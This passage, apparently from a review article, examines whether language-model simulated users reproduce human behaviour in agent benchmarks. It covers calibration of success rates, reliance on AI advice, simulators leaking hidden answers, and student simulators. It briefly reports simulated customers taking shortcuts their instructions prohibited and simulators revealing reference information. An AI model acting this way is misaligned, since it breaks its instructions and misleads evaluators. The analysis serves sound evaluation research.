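Overestimation seems to be more common. If the bins have roughly equal weight, the published averages imply that success rates were lower with people than with simulated customers in nearly every bin above 0%. That would fit the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose agent also succeeded less often with people than with most simulators.

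To test the finding properly, researchers could keep the tasks in their bins, run the simulator five more times and compare the new runs with the results from people. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem differently, by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulators, so that no single simulator has much influence on the bins used to judge it. They also compared groups of people with one another, which gave a calibration error of 8.1 points. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer, its error was also 8.1 points, and most of the other models had errors between 9 and 19.

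### Six measures in one index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + E + (100 − C)) / 6

The four D scores cover communication style, the amount of information given, clarification, and reactions to errors. E measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's, and C is the calibration error in percentage points.

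Each D score is an average over several habits. If a habit has the rate M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o gets 200 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For very short turns it gets about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Newer or more capable models were not always more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, although scores rose from one GPT model to the next.

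The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 is hard to interpret because the index averages very different measures. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60.3, although Claude's calibration error was less than half GPT-5.1's (8.1 points against 17.2). That advantage adds only 1.5 points to Claude's index, while its lower score for reactions to errors subtracts 6.5. Yet the score for reactions to errors is based on counting certain words in all turns, whether or not the agent had made an error.

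The calibration error is therefore the first measure to check when estimating a success rate. The D scores are more useful to evaluators who want realistic transcripts, for example to study how an agent deals with terse customers.

The D scores compare whole groups, so they can also miss faults in individual conversations. If half the simulated customers were extremely polite and the other half were never polite, their average could still match people's. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who propose a rival set of measures, tested the behavioural part of the index on simulated users they had deliberately altered. It scored normal groups above groups told to approve broken work in about 55% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the altered users instead stated all their requirements at the start, a habit the index is meant to detect, the figure rose only to 61%.

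### Ratings and the automatic score

After each conversation, participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues filled in a survey about the agent, and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's average rating for whether the agent seemed human was 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale, a gap of more than half the scale's range. Its average rating was also 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

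The interface may have contributed to the difference in how human the agent seemed. It showed participants some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, which a customer would not normally see.

The automatic score was also barely related to whether the human customers thought the task had succeeded. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that were automatically scored 0 and in about 67% of those scored 1.

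The program may have been right in some of those cases. A customer can't see the database, and may leave satisfied even if the agent ordered the wrong keyboard. In other conversations, the agent correctly refused a request that the company's policy did not allow. Customers could mark this outcome in the survey, and the program gave 81% of these conversations a 1. But in some cases the agent may have solved the problem in a way the designers had not expected, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and scoring rules.

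The comparison of 63.6% with 77.8% is still fair in one respect, because the same program scored both. But the scores measure how often the database ended up as the designers expected, and are weak evidence of how many customers were satisfied.

The program can also miss faults in the simulated customer. *ARGUS* (2026) gives examples in which the database ended up correct only because the simulated customer took a shortcut its instructions prohibited. With the least reliable combination of simulator and model, the rate of such false positives reached 64.7%.

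### People acting from a script

Like the participants in the medical trial, the human customers were playing a role and had to remember what somebody else wanted. Some scripts make this difficult. In one retail task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. They want to split the payment or, if that is impossible, cancel the most expensive item. If that fails too, they want to switch everything to cheaper versions, and as a last resort cancel the order. A language model has this list in its prompt throughout the conversation, but a person has to keep looking back at the instructions. Few real customers would have so many fallback plans, and those who did would know them without a script.

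This could explain some of the failures with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

They attribute the customers' errors to ambiguity, misunderstandings and instructions that people followed only in part. Real customers are often ambiguous too, but they have no script to misread. Success rates with real customers might therefore be higher than the 45.2% and 63.6% the studies found. They might also be lower, because real customers can be upset, in a hurry or unwilling to answer questions. To find out, researchers would need to run the test with people who have real orders and problems.

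Judging by the table, developers who use simulated customers to find faults would spend more of their time correcting the agent's own mistakes, and would see fewer conversations in which the agent has to notice a customer's misunderstanding.

### Newer models as simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators include GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested two later models against 483 of the same human conversations. The agent succeeded in 61% of those conversations. With an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 Mini missed this rate by 9 percentage points and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite missed it by 21. Both are small models in their families, so the results don't show how the largest recent models would do.

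Their experiment also casts doubt on whether more natural customers give more accurate scores. One method of adding personas made Gemini's customers much more natural by the researchers' main measure, but increased the error in the success rate from 21 points to 34. The measure favoured that method because both were based on the same list of features. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt made GPT-5 mini more humanlike in some respects, but its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

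Like *PersonaChatBench*, other benchmarks have tried newer simulators but mostly checked whether they followed instructions, not whether they resembled people. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulated customer's messages for errors. Errors serious enough to affect the result appeared in 23.9% of conversations when GLM-5.2 played the customer and in 50.0% when Qwen3.5 did. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), human reviewers found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

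The choice of simulator does not always change the score as much as Seshadri and colleagues found. *BizAgentBench* (2026) reports that scores varied little between simulators, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes its simulator as stable, although an agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. A difference of about 5 points could change the order of two similar agents.

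## Do simulated users accept wrong AI advice as often as people do?

There is little direct evidence on this question. In the closest comparison, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) found that most of the language models they tested relied on an AI's answers much less than people did, while one relied on them much more. However, their task measured whether users would rely on an answer before knowing if it was right. Other experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice, and they provide figures for a simulated user to match.

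### Measuring reliance on advice

An evaluation of reliance has to cover underreliance (rejecting right advice) as well as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments that try to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Someone who lacks this ability will still get good results by accepting everything an accurate system suggests.

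The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the participant's decision matches. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. A clerk who independently made the same mistake as the AI would be counted as relying on it.

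Many experiments therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice. They look at the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's, and count how often the person switched. For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a clerk first puts a repair at $1,000, the AI says $2,000 and the clerk settles on $1,300, the weight is 0.3.

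The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Across all cases, the AI was right 77% of the time, and the person started with the same wrong answer as the AI roughly 10% of the time. These averages allow a rough estimate of what an agreement measure would have shown, assuming people who already agreed with the AI kept their answer.

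| | Measured by final agreement | Measured by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | about 55% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected | about 18% | 66% |

People accept too much wrong advice by the first measure, but their main fault by the second is ignoring correct advice. An evaluator comparing a simulated user with published human figures must therefore use the same measure for both.

Asking users how much they trust the advice cannot replace either measure. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

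### How a simulator can create false complementarity

Suppose an AI answers 80% of questions correctly. People accept its advice 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. When they reject the advice, they work out the answer themselves, possibly reaching the same answer as the AI, and are right half the time. A simulated user does the same, except that it accepts wrong advice only 20% of the time.

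| Out of 1,000 questions | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 800) | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | 120 | 40 |
| Advice rejected | 160 | 240 |
| Right answers after rejecting advice | 80 | 120 |
| Team score | 80% | 84% |

The real team does no better than the AI alone, but the simulated team beats the AI by four points. A developer who relied on the simulation would wrongly report human-AI complementarity.

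The general formula is

team score = p × [a + (1 − a) × r] + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × r

where p is the AI's accuracy, a and b are the shares of right and wrong advice that the user accepts, and r is the user's success rate after rejecting advice. In this example, an error of one percentage point in b changes the team score by only 0.1 points, while the same error in a changes it by 0.4 points. A simulator that accepted all the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice would also produce a team score of 84%. Evaluators therefore need to check both rates, even if overreliance is their main concern.

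A simulated user can match people's overall acceptance rate but accept wrong advice at a different rate, which changes the team score. The people in the example accept 84% of all advice. A simulated user who accepted 84% of both the right and the wrong advice would match that rate, with a team score of 75%. One who accepted all the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice would also match it, but with a team score of 88%.

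### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Wang and Hu based their comparison on *Rel-A.I.*, a 2025 study by Kaitlyn Zhou, Jena Hwang and colleagues. In the part Wang and Hu used, 50 people saw questions along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, which expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty but didn't give the answer. They chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The 90 questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law.

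Depending on the subject, people relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time, moderately worded ones 50% to 60%, and weakly worded ones 6% to 15%.

Wang and Hu gave the same questions to language models, with openings such as "I'm certain it's", "I think it's" and "I'm not sure it's". They asked four small models to say whether they would rely on the answer or look it up, and repeated the questions 48 times. In a separate test of four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they measured the probability each model gave to each of two lettered options. They swapped the letters and averaged the results, because models can favour one letter.

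The table gives average reliance rates across the five subjects for people and six of the models.

| | Strong wording | Moderate wording | Weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen 72B (from probabilities) | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| Mistral Small (from probabilities) | 43% | 33% | 11% |

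Mistral Small came closest to people, but its reliance rates for the 15 combinations of subject and wording differed from theirs by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It relied on weakly worded answers about as often as people did, but on strongly worded ones only half as often. Stronger wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32.

This error matters when testing whether a confident tone misleads users. If the rates in the table also held for strongly worded wrong answers, people would accept 87% of them and Mistral Small would accept 43%. A test with simulated users would then underestimate the harm of confident mistakes by about half.

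### Small differences between subjects

A simulator with the wrong reliance rates could still be useful if it correctly showed on which subjects people rely more. Wang and Hu therefore compared reliance between every pair of subjects, keeping the wording the same. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu estimate that results from a new group of 50 people would be off by about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, which is closer to the human results than any of the four larger models came.

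Qwen 0.5B also scored 4.6 on this measure, because it looked up every answer and so showed no differences between subjects. So when effects are small, a simulator can have a low error without reacting to anything.

Correlations can also be misleading. Qwen 72B's 15 rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's rates, but differed from them by 30.9 points on average. Ignoring the subject and using the average human rate for each level of wording would give a correlation of 0.94. So a model can get a high correlation mainly by recognising that "certain" expresses more confidence than "not sure".

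Wang and Hu also gave the small models descriptions of people with different levels of trivia knowledge, habits of checking answers and experience with chatbots. These descriptions reduced Phi-3.5 mini's average error in reliance rates from 37.8 points to 20.0, which was lower than even Mistral Small's. However, they raised its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 points to 17.2.

They then showed three of the models each question with all five of the agent's possible specialties. With strong wording, Mistral Small relied on the agent 13.3 points more when the agent's specialty matched the question. This seems sensible, but *Rel-A.I.* always matched the specialty to the question, so there are no human results to compare it with.

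The study tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024, and today's leading models might behave differently. *Rel-A.I.* published average rates but not each person's choices or which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. Only eight of the 30 differences between subjects were clearly distinguishable from chance in the human data, and all eight compared mathematics or algebra with a humanities subject. The study is also a preprint about a single task, and Wang and Hu report substantial help from AI research agents.

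The task measures reliance rather than overreliance, because participants could not see the AI's answer and so could not catch a mistake in it. In ordinary work, people usually see the advice before deciding whether to follow it. A simulator might notice errors that people miss, and this task could not detect that difference.

### Experiments with explanations and wrong advice

Researchers have also used simulated participants to test whether explanations improve people's decisions. In an early example, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions.

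*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on adaptations of five human studies. One of these studies, by Chen and colleagues, was about reliance on AI advice. Participants classified people from census data, either without help or with AI advice and an explanation. The explanation showed either which features had influenced the AI or similar past cases. Participants were most accurate when shown similar cases and least accurate when shown the features.

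Four of the 14 models put the three conditions in the same order as people, and another came close, with two conditions tied. The other nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. With only three conditions, a random order would match people's order one time in six and have a positive correlation half the time. All 14 correlations were positive, which is some evidence that simulated users can help choose between explanations. But the comparison ranked the conditions by accuracy, so a model could get the order right while accepting far more or far less wrong advice than people.

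In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers from an AI. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A simulator meant for testing explanations should reproduce all of these effects, because its average accuracy could match people's even if it made errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

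*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) offers a suitable procedure for testing this. Participants answered 30 questions in a row. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Some participants were doctors diagnosing written cases, and others were graduates answering school science questions. The researchers generated the advice themselves, so they knew which predictions were wrong and controlled how often errors occurred.

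When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right diagnoses that contradicted theirs, compared with 40% otherwise. A simulated doctor with the right average could therefore still be wrong at both ends if its willingness to accept advice never changed. (Changes in trust over weeks or months raise further problems.)

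Srinivasan and Thomason also made participants wait before deciding, which reduced overreliance but not underreliance. A simulator would probably not reproduce this effect on its own, since a language model does nothing while it waits. The designer could let the model write more reasoning instead, but would need human data to know how much reasoning matches a pause of a given length.

### Models of how people use advice

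Berger and colleagues explain reliance using signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two things from their general tendency to say yes. In the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, let HR be the share of right advice the person adopts and FAR the share of wrong advice. Then

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive c means that the person tends to reject advice, whatever its quality. The averages of 34% and 20% from the ten datasets give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. In other words, people were poor at distinguishing right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds.

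For tasks with two possible answers, and if people's mistakes are independent of the AI's, the team score is

H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − H) × A × HR

where H and A are the accuracy of the human and the AI alone. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts right advice. The table uses this formula to compare people with two invented simulators, when the human alone is right 70% of the time and the AI alone 80%.

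| Partner | d′ | c | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% | 75% |
| Simulator that agrees more readily | 0.43 | 0 | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| Simulator that spots errors better | 2.00 | 0.63 | 65% | 5% | 85% |

The simulator that agrees more readily accepts twice as much wrong advice as people do, but its team score is still higher than that of teams with real people. Accepting more of the AI's advice raises the score on balance because the AI is right more often than the person. We therefore can't tell from a team score that is too high whether a simulator accepts too much wrong advice or too little.

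The model fits the human data fairly well. Berger and colleagues used it to predict whether people would do better with AI advice or with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It was right in 37 of 41 comparisons. But human accuracy, d′ and c all varied between datasets, so an evaluator should estimate them from people doing the same task.

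Other models describe how people decide whether to accept advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes that people follow their own judgment when they feel confident and otherwise accept the AI's advice with a probability that depends on how often it has contradicted them when they were confident. *A race to belief* (2025) applies a model from psychology to students' choices between AI and human informants. It treats a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence and distinguishes three factors: the student's initial preference for one informant, the speed of the build-up, and the amount of evidence the student requires. Researchers could use such models to compare simulated users with people in other ways, for example by checking whether a simulated user accepts an AI's advice less often after the AI contradicts one of the user's confident answers.

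### Why simulated users might rely differently

One possible cause is that developers train language models to be agreeable, which would lower c. The evidence for this is mixed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice from another language model. Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would, but they were more likely to keep their first answer if they could see it than if it was hidden. An evaluator's results might therefore depend on whether the simulated user's prompt includes its earlier answer. Agreeableness also can't explain why most of Wang and Hu's models relied on the agent less than people did, although it might explain Phi-3.5 mini.

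Those models may have looked up so many answers because it cost them nothing. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes earlier research that treats overreliance partly as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the ease of accepting it. In a simple version, a person accepts the advice without checking if

q × L < k

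where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the cost of a mistake and k is the cost of checking. Suppose a clerk thinks one claim in ten is wrong, and a mistake takes 20 minutes to put right. Accepting the advice then costs two minutes on average. If checking takes five minutes, the clerk will accept the advice, but if the assistant highlights the relevant document and checking takes one minute, the clerk will check.

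A simulated user in the *Rel-A.I.* task only had to state that it would look up the answer, so k, the effort of checking, was effectively zero. Such a simulator would check every claim with or without the highlighted document, so a test that used it would not show the document's benefit. The designer could tell the simulator that it is busy or penalize it for each check, but would have to set the penalty by observing how often real clerks check. Ibrahim and colleagues expect people to accept AI output without proper checking when a task demands more time or thought than they can give it.

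Finally, the simulated user may already know the answer, which would raise d′ and let it reject wrong advice that would fool a person. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people. Kenny and colleagues had the same problem in a second reliance task, text classification. They left it out of their main results because the models did so well without advice that the AI could help them only a little.

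## Simulated partners that know too much

A simulated partner can inflate a team's score in two ways. If it can do the task itself, the evaluator credits the assistant with the simulator's skill. Benchmark designers may also give it hidden information, such as reference code, target documents or a diagnosis, so that it can answer the assistant's questions. It may then reveal more than a real user could.

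### Two short dialogues

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a simulated user will answer its own question. In one example, the user asks for the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved and offers four choices: beast, ugly, ugliness and satellite. The assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. In 2,000 dialogues of this kind, GPT-4o as the user offered an answer about 61% of the time, although it was playing someone who wanted to know. A benchmark that scored only the final answer would credit the assistant for questions it had failed to answer. Real people would sometimes guess too, and the researchers have no human figure for comparison.

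*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints in full a dialogue in which a simulated user passes hidden information to the assistant. The user wants a Python function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The simulated user can see the reference code, but the assistant, GPT-4o, cannot. GPT-4o asks for the criteria, and the user mentions ancestry and documents but claims not to know the exact percentage. When GPT-4o asks again, the user gives the threshold, 0.25, and the exact name of a field in the data, "recognised_tribe". An official who wanted this function might well know the 25% rule, but would be unlikely to know the field's name in the reference code.

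### Running the simulator alone

An evaluator can find out how much skill a simulator brings by having it do the tasks without the AI system and comparing its score with that of unaided people. The simulator should have the same prompt and materials as in the team sessions, because a prompt meant to limit its skill may not work.

Suppose unaided people solve 50% of a set of tasks, the simulator alone solves 74%, and simulated partners with an assistant solve 78%. The assistant adds only 4 points to the simulator's own score, but comparing the simulated partners with unaided people makes the gain look like 28 points.

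apparent uplift = (simulated team − simulator alone) + (simulator alone − people alone)

28 = 4 + 24

So 24 of the 28 points come from replacing people with a more skilled simulated partner. The remaining 4 points are also a poor estimate of the assistant's value to people, because a partner who already solves 74% of the tasks has little left to gain, whereas people might go from 50% to 65% with the same assistant. The baseline is enough to show that this simulator is unsuitable, but measuring the real uplift requires sessions with people.

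The baseline can't show whether a simulator leaks hidden information, because a simulator that has the reference code could score close to 100% alone by copying it, no matter how little it revealed in conversation.

### Simulators that hold the reference solution

The tribe task comes from ColBench, a benchmark that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues built for assistants that write code or design web pages with a user. They gave the simulator the finished product so that it could answer questions faithfully and so that a program could score the assistant's work against the same product. They concede that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the result.

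In the programming tasks, the simulated user answers briefly in plain language and writes no code. The conversation lasts at most ten rounds, and the assistant's function must then pass ten hidden tests. GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2% of tasks when it had to answer immediately and on 40.4% when it could talk to the simulated user. Part of this gain is legitimate, because the opening request leaves out details that any assistant would need to ask about. The experiment doesn't separate that part from gains due to help that a real user couldn't give.

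The hidden tests may even require such help. If they store a tribe's status under "recognised_tribe", a function that looks for "recognized" will fail, however well the assistant understood the rule. Two other assistants that attempted the tribe task guessed "recognized".

The simulated user also gave the assistants different information. It told two of them the 25% threshold, but when the third kept asking about the ratio, the simulated user said it wasn't sure. Some of the difference between the assistants' scores could therefore reflect what the simulated user happened to disclose.

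In the web-design tasks, the simulated user sees the assistant's page beside the target page and describes the differences. This access makes its feedback less realistic. In one printed dialogue, it refers to "the ground truth design", which no client would do. Its feedback is also unreliable, even though it can see the target, because it describes the target's text as centred, then right-aligned, then centred again.

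### Hints that pass a leak check

*Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) has stricter safeguards. It presents PaperPilot, an agent that searches for scientific papers, and a benchmark in which each case has between 6 and 15 hidden target papers. Before searching, the agent asks up to four or five questions, each with three to five possible answers. The simulated user, played by Qwen3.5-397B, can see the details of the target papers, and either chooses an option or writes a short reply. The reply then goes through several checks:

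1. The simulator's prompt forbids it to mention titles, authors or other identifying information.
2. A program searches the reply for parts of the target papers' titles and for their authors' names.
3. A smaller language model looks for less direct leaks.
4. If either check finds a leak, the simulator writes a new reply.
5. If the new replies keep leaking, a general statement of preference replaces them.

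These checks should stop the simulator from naming a paper, but its choices between options can still reveal information about the target papers. If all the target papers are recent studies of medical images, a simulator that has seen them can choose "recent" and "medical" each time the agent offers those options. Five questions with four options each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 different sets of answers, which in the extreme case could narrow 4,000 candidate papers to about four. A researcher who hasn't found the papers yet can state preferences, but can't tailor them to those papers.

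The measured gains were far below that extreme. GPT-5.4 using web search placed at least one target paper in its top five in 79.0% of cases with questions and 72.5% without them. The benchmark can't measure how much of this improvement would remain with a user who didn't know the targets.

Six volunteers also tried the systems. They were satisfied with 74.7% of the papers that PaperPilot found and 32.0% of those from GPT-5.4. With the simulated user, GPT-5.4 with web search had done slightly better than PaperPilot (79.0% against 77.0%). This reversal doesn't prove that leakage distorted the benchmark, because the two measures differ and only six people took part, but it makes a larger test with people worthwhile.

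*IDRBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, measured how often its simulated users revealed report content. GPT-5.5 classified 1,816 of their replies and found that 38 (2.09%) contained conclusions, figures or other material that belonged in the report. No people checked these labels. The classification would also miss a hint phrased as a preference, because it counts preferences as acceptable.

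### Giving the simulator less to reveal

A simulator can't leak information it never received. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests personal assistants, the simulated user makes requests from a prepared list and isn't given the preferences the assistant is supposed to work out. In some tasks the assistant can ask for more information and receives an answer the designers wrote in advance, so every assistant that asks the same question gets the same information. But an assistant may ask a sensible question the designers didn't foresee, and score lower than it would with a person who could answer.

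The simulated programmers in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) have more freedom. Their instructions describe what the user wants, but not how the benchmark will grade the work. If the instructions don't cover a detail, the simulator should give a reply such as "not sure, your call" instead of inventing one. Separate rules govern what it reveals and when it corrects the agent. However, the simulator may inspect the code privately before approving it. This is realistic for a user who reviews code, but if the user is supposed to be a novice, the simulator's skill as a reviewer could raise the score.

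Limiting the information given to a simulator doesn't remove what it learned in training, as the simulated patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed.

Hidden information can also reach the system under test through the description of the task. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) studied benchmarks that use old hospital records to test diagnostic agents. When an agent orders a test that the patient never had, a simulator invents the result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt. The researchers ran the same simulators with and without the diagnosis. Including it made a difference of at most 1.4 percentage points in how strongly the invented laboratory results pointed to the right answer.

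The case descriptions had a much larger effect, because they came from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. Four language models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

| What the models read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% |
| A summary of the kind benchmarks use | 39.7% |
| The history from the discharge notes | 45.3% |

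Deleting the names of diagnoses left these gaps unchanged. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut), gave similar clues. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since doctors also question patients on arrival and the database doesn't record those conversations. An evaluator who wrote a simulated patient's script from discharge notes would still risk having the patient state the doctor's conclusions.

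The comparison with and without the diagnosis is harder to apply to a simulated user, which may need some hidden information to answer reasonable questions. ColBench's designers could instead compare a simulator that sees the reference code with one that sees only a short brief of what a customer would know. The difference in the assistants' scores would indicate how much the simulator's access to the code contributes to them.

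### Weaker models make different mistakes

If the simulated partner is too skilled, designers can use a weaker model, as CentaurBench does for its simulated worker. But even a model that scores the same as people when working alone may not lead to the same team score, because the team score also depends on which tasks the partner can do.

In this invented example, the AI fails on 30 of 100 tasks, and the person and the weak model each solve 50 alone.

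| Partner | Solved alone | Solved among the AI's 30 failures | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Weak model | 50 | 5 | 75 |

The best possible score is what the team would get if it kept every right answer that either member has. The weak model passes the simulator-alone check, yet its team can't score above 75, perhaps because two language models tend to fail on the same tasks. Evaluators therefore need to compare the simulator with people task by task. A weak model can also behave in a way that no person does. For example, the smallest model Wang and Hu tested looked up every answer.

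Weaker models sometimes simulate users better. In the staged dialogues by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o. When the assistant suggested a different topic, GPT-4o mini was also more likely to insist on its original question (89% against 71%). A user has to hold on to a goal and may say very little, so training a model to be more thorough and agreeable can make it worse at simulating users even as it improves as an assistant. But among OpenAI's models in the τ-bench study, the newer ones generally resembled people more closely.

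### Training on what users wrote

To avoid these habits, Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b then learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to stop where the real user had stopped. They started from a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, because this matched real users' text better than starting from an assistant. In the staged dialogues, UserLM-8b kept to the user's role 94% of the time.

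They next tested how the choice of simulated user affected an assistant's results. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout, and each simulator held ten conversations about each of 65 mathematics and programming problems.

| Simulated user | GPT-4o's score as the assistant |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 57.4% |

The researchers attribute the fall of 17 points to more realistic simulated users, who vary their wording and reveal what they want at different speeds. However, no people attempted these problems, so the experiment can't show whether 57.4% or 74.6% is closer to the assistant's score with real users. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands, such as a particular name for a function. An assistant can't solve a problem if the user leaves out a necessary number, and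 following an added demand could make otherwise correct code fail an automatic test. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but nobody has measured whether they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

UserLM-8b may be less suited to simulating customers in customer service. When Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with people on τ-bench, it scored 62.0 on their index of realism, well below the best prompted model's 76.0. Its calibration error was 14.0 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. It was trained on general chats with ChatGPT, which may have prepared it poorly to follow a customer's detailed script. Naous and colleagues, who trained the model, recommend simulated users for finding faults that affect many people, and real participants for learning about experts or particular groups.

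### Simulated students who make students' mistakes

Simulating a learner is an especially hard test because a capable model has to produce the wrong answers that learners give. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) used data from an introductory programming course at Berkeley, where students can resubmit a program until it passes every test and an AI tutor comments on each failed attempt. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 6,911 submissions from 445 students, together with the tutor's comments. The models then had to write the next attempt for students from another year, given those students' earlier attempts and the tutor's comments.

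The table covers problems that also appeared in the training data. A pass rate is the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. The middle column compares the overall distributions of pass rates, and the last column compares each simulated attempt with the same student's real one.

| Simulator | Distance from students' pass rates as a group (points) | Average error for the individual attempt (points) |
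|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 33.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, prompted | 37.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 8.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, fine-tuned | 8.3 | 27.9 |

GPT-5 was furthest from the students, presumably because it wrote working code where they were still making mistakes. The small prompted models came closer, but fine-tuning models of the same size reduced the group distance by about three-quarters. The fine-tuned models also came closest to the students in style, length and structure, including on problems new to them. They imitated the class much better than they imitated individual students, missing a student's next pass rate by 28 points on average.

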